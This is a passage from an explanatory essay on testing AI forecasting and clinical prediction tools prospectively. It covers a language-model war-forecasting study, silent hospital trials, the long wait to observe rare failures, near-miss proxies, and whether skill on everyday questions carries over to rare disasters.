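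The written answers show some of the reasons. On the eve of the attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning was that the American deployment was too large to withdraw without a loss of credibility. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks. Gemini later rated British involvement fairly likely because opposition politicians were demanding it, while Claude's answer cited Britain's lack of warships in the Gulf. Before the attack, every model predicted a fairly quick settlement. By 6 March, they typically predicted four to eight weeks of fighting before even a fragile pause.

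These scores are one minus the average absolute error, a scale that rewards confident answers over honest ones. Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge that assertive estimates can inflate a model's score, so GPT-5.4's last-place score of 0.63 may partly reflect cautious estimates.

The test was also only partly prospective. The researchers chose the eleven moments afterwards, by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, and they may have written many of the questions then too. One answer listed under 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. Either some later news reached the model or the answer belongs to another date. Writing each day's questions the evening before and storing the answers at once would avoid both problems.

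All 42 questions also concern one war, so their answers depend on one another. If the errors on any two questions had a correlation of 0.2, the 42 would carry about as much information as 4.6 independent questions (42 / (1 + 41 × 0.2)). Because the researchers picked a crisis that became a war, the study can't show how often the same models would predict war during a standoff that ended peacefully.

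A single crisis can still reveal how a tool behaves. The models produced coherent analysis from more than a thousand unselected articles, a task closer to an analyst's work in 1941 than reading any file assembled after Pearl Harbor. Their mistakes also suggest specific tests for other cases, such as whether a tool gives too much weight to politicians' speeches. During the war, the models forecast how it would end, and the researchers saved those forecasts so others can score them without hindsight.

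### Running a tool in silence

Tournaments concern public events, but an organisation can test a tool on its own decisions by running it silently. The tool processes live cases and logs its alerts, but the staff making the decisions don't see them. Because nobody acts on the alerts, they can't prevent a failure and then be counted as false alarms.

*The silent trial* describes using this method to test a model that classified kidney ultrasounds at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto. The model's AUC, the measure of ranking used for the sepsis alerts, was 0.90 on past data but 0.50 on live data. If the hospital had relied on the original backtest, doctors would have received predictions no better than guessing. The researchers looked for changes in the data and sources of bias, and added other clinical information. The revised model scored 0.85 on data from the first silent trial and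 0.91 in a second one. The second figure is probably better evidence, since the first comes from the data that exposed the fault.

One reason for such a collapse is that testers often select past cases using facts nobody had at the time, as *DEPLOYR*, a paper on hospital software, points out. An audit regulator might, for instance, leave out companies that stopped publishing accounts during the following year. A live tool has to assess those companies too, because nobody yet knows which ones will stop publishing.

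The base rate can also change. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a model that researchers ran silently at a hospital for a month in 2020. Patients got worse after 10.1% of the 375 scans, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. For a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, that change alone would reduce precision from about 50% to 31%.

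It is hard to keep a tool that runs silently from influencing decisions. A clinician, Rickard, oversaw the SickKids model while it ran silently. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, she learned to anticipate the model's answers, and over three years the share of children she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers attribute the change to her exposure to the model. This may have been good for the children, but it means the tool was already influencing care. An organisation can reduce the problem by giving the log only to people who make none of the decisions.

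Even a silent run in which nobody sees the alerts measures only whether the alerts are right. Testing whether they improve decisions requires showing them to someone, preferably in a randomised trial.

### Waiting for thirty failures

The main drawback of a prospective test for rare failures is how long it takes. If one decision in 1,000 leads to failure, a tester would need to follow 30 / 0.001 = 30,000 decisions, on average, to observe 30 failures. To have a 95% chance of observing at least 30, the tester would need to follow about 39,500.

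| Decisions a year | Expected wait for 30 failures | Wait for a 95% chance of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (the agency in earlier examples) | 3 years | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 30 years | 40 years |
| 50 (a busy launch board) | 600 years | 790 years |

Thirty failures would still give only a rough estimate of the tool's sensitivity. If the tool caught 24 of them, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 90%. Even at the agency, the developer would have replaced the tool several times before thirty failures accumulated. Several organisations could pool their cases, but only if they use the same version of the tool on similar decisions.

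Errors in the records matter more as failures become rarer. Paleka and colleagues cite a 1 to 5% error rate when an AI search tool determined the answers to forecasting questions. If the agency wrongly recorded 1% of its sound projects as failures, its records would include about 100 false failures a year alongside the ten real ones.

#### Near misses and intermediate events

Testers usually shorten the wait for a failure by predicting something more common that tends to precede it. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, recommends silent trials that measure an earlier outcome correlated with the one that matters. For the shuttle, O-ring damage would have been a natural choice. It occurred on seven of the 23 earlier flights in the records, so testers could have checked a tool's forecasts against seven events before any shuttle was lost.

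If near misses occur in one decision in 100, the agency would see 30 of them in under four months. But a tool that predicts near misses well may not predict disasters well. Suppose 60% of disasters come from causes that also produce near misses, and the rest come from causes that don't. If a tool catches 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, a test on near misses would put its sensitivity at 90%, but its sensitivity across all disasters would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%.

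The records can also mislead, because many near misses enter the files only if someone reports them. A careful team that reports its mistakes may therefore look more dangerous than a team that hides them, and a tool tested on these records could learn to predict how honestly teams report instead of how safe they are. Measurements that people take on every project, such as the condition of a part after use, are much better. An event that depends on the overseer's judgement, such as an auditor's decision to investigate further, brings back the problem of copying, because the tool may just predict what the auditor already thinks.

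Before using near misses as a substitute for disasters, a tester can check old records to see whether projects with near misses later failed more often than others. Hindsight isn't a problem here, because the check measures how the two events are related rather than the tool's ability to predict them. If the link is weak, success at predicting near misses is little evidence that the tool can predict disasters.

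### From everyday questions to rare disasters

It is reasonable to doubt that AI systems' ability to forecast car deliveries helps with the next Challenger, partly because tournament scores barely reflect skill with rare events. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing special about the even-odds questions gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing special about the rare events but is moderately good at the even-odds questions gets a better score, about 0.10. If failures occur in one in 1,000 cases, perfect foresight would improve the average score by only 0.001 over a constant forecast.

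Overseers also need answers to conditional questions. A launch board wants to know what will happen if it launches tomorrow and what will happen if it waits, but it will observe only one of the two. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that models did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now studying the problem with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. This lets them observe both outcomes, but only for decisions made in the game.

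Past frequencies can also be a poor guide in a field that is changing fast. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year at 5%. It did so within months. Events with a 5% chance do happen, so one miss proves little, but Alexander describes a pattern of underestimating AI progress every year. A tool's record on elections and car sales may therefore be weak evidence that it can help oversee AI development.

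But some skills probably carry over. Finding relevant documents, starting from a sensible base rate and changing an estimate by the right amount all help in forecasting both car deliveries and launch risks. A general forecasting tool that can't beat a constant forecast on ordinary questions is unlikely to do better on harder ones. This reasoning is weaker for a specialised tool, which might detect a failing seal but be unable to forecast Tesla's deliveries. The most relevant everyday questions come from the activity being overseen, such as whether a component will pass its next inspection.

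The agency can measure how far the tool's skill extends by testing it on increasingly rare events. In a year, the agency's 10,000 projects might include 1,000 serious delays, 100 failed safety inspections and ten disasters. Suppose the agency sets the false-alarm rate at 5% for each kind of event. If the tool catches 80% of the delays but only 50% of the failed inspections, it would be unwise to expect it to catch 80% of disasters. If it catches 80% of both, that expectation is more reasonable, and the ten disasters can test it. A tool that catches 80% of disasters on average would catch five or fewer out of ten only about 3% of the time, so a single year could give the agency good reason to abandon the expectation, although confirming it would take much longer.
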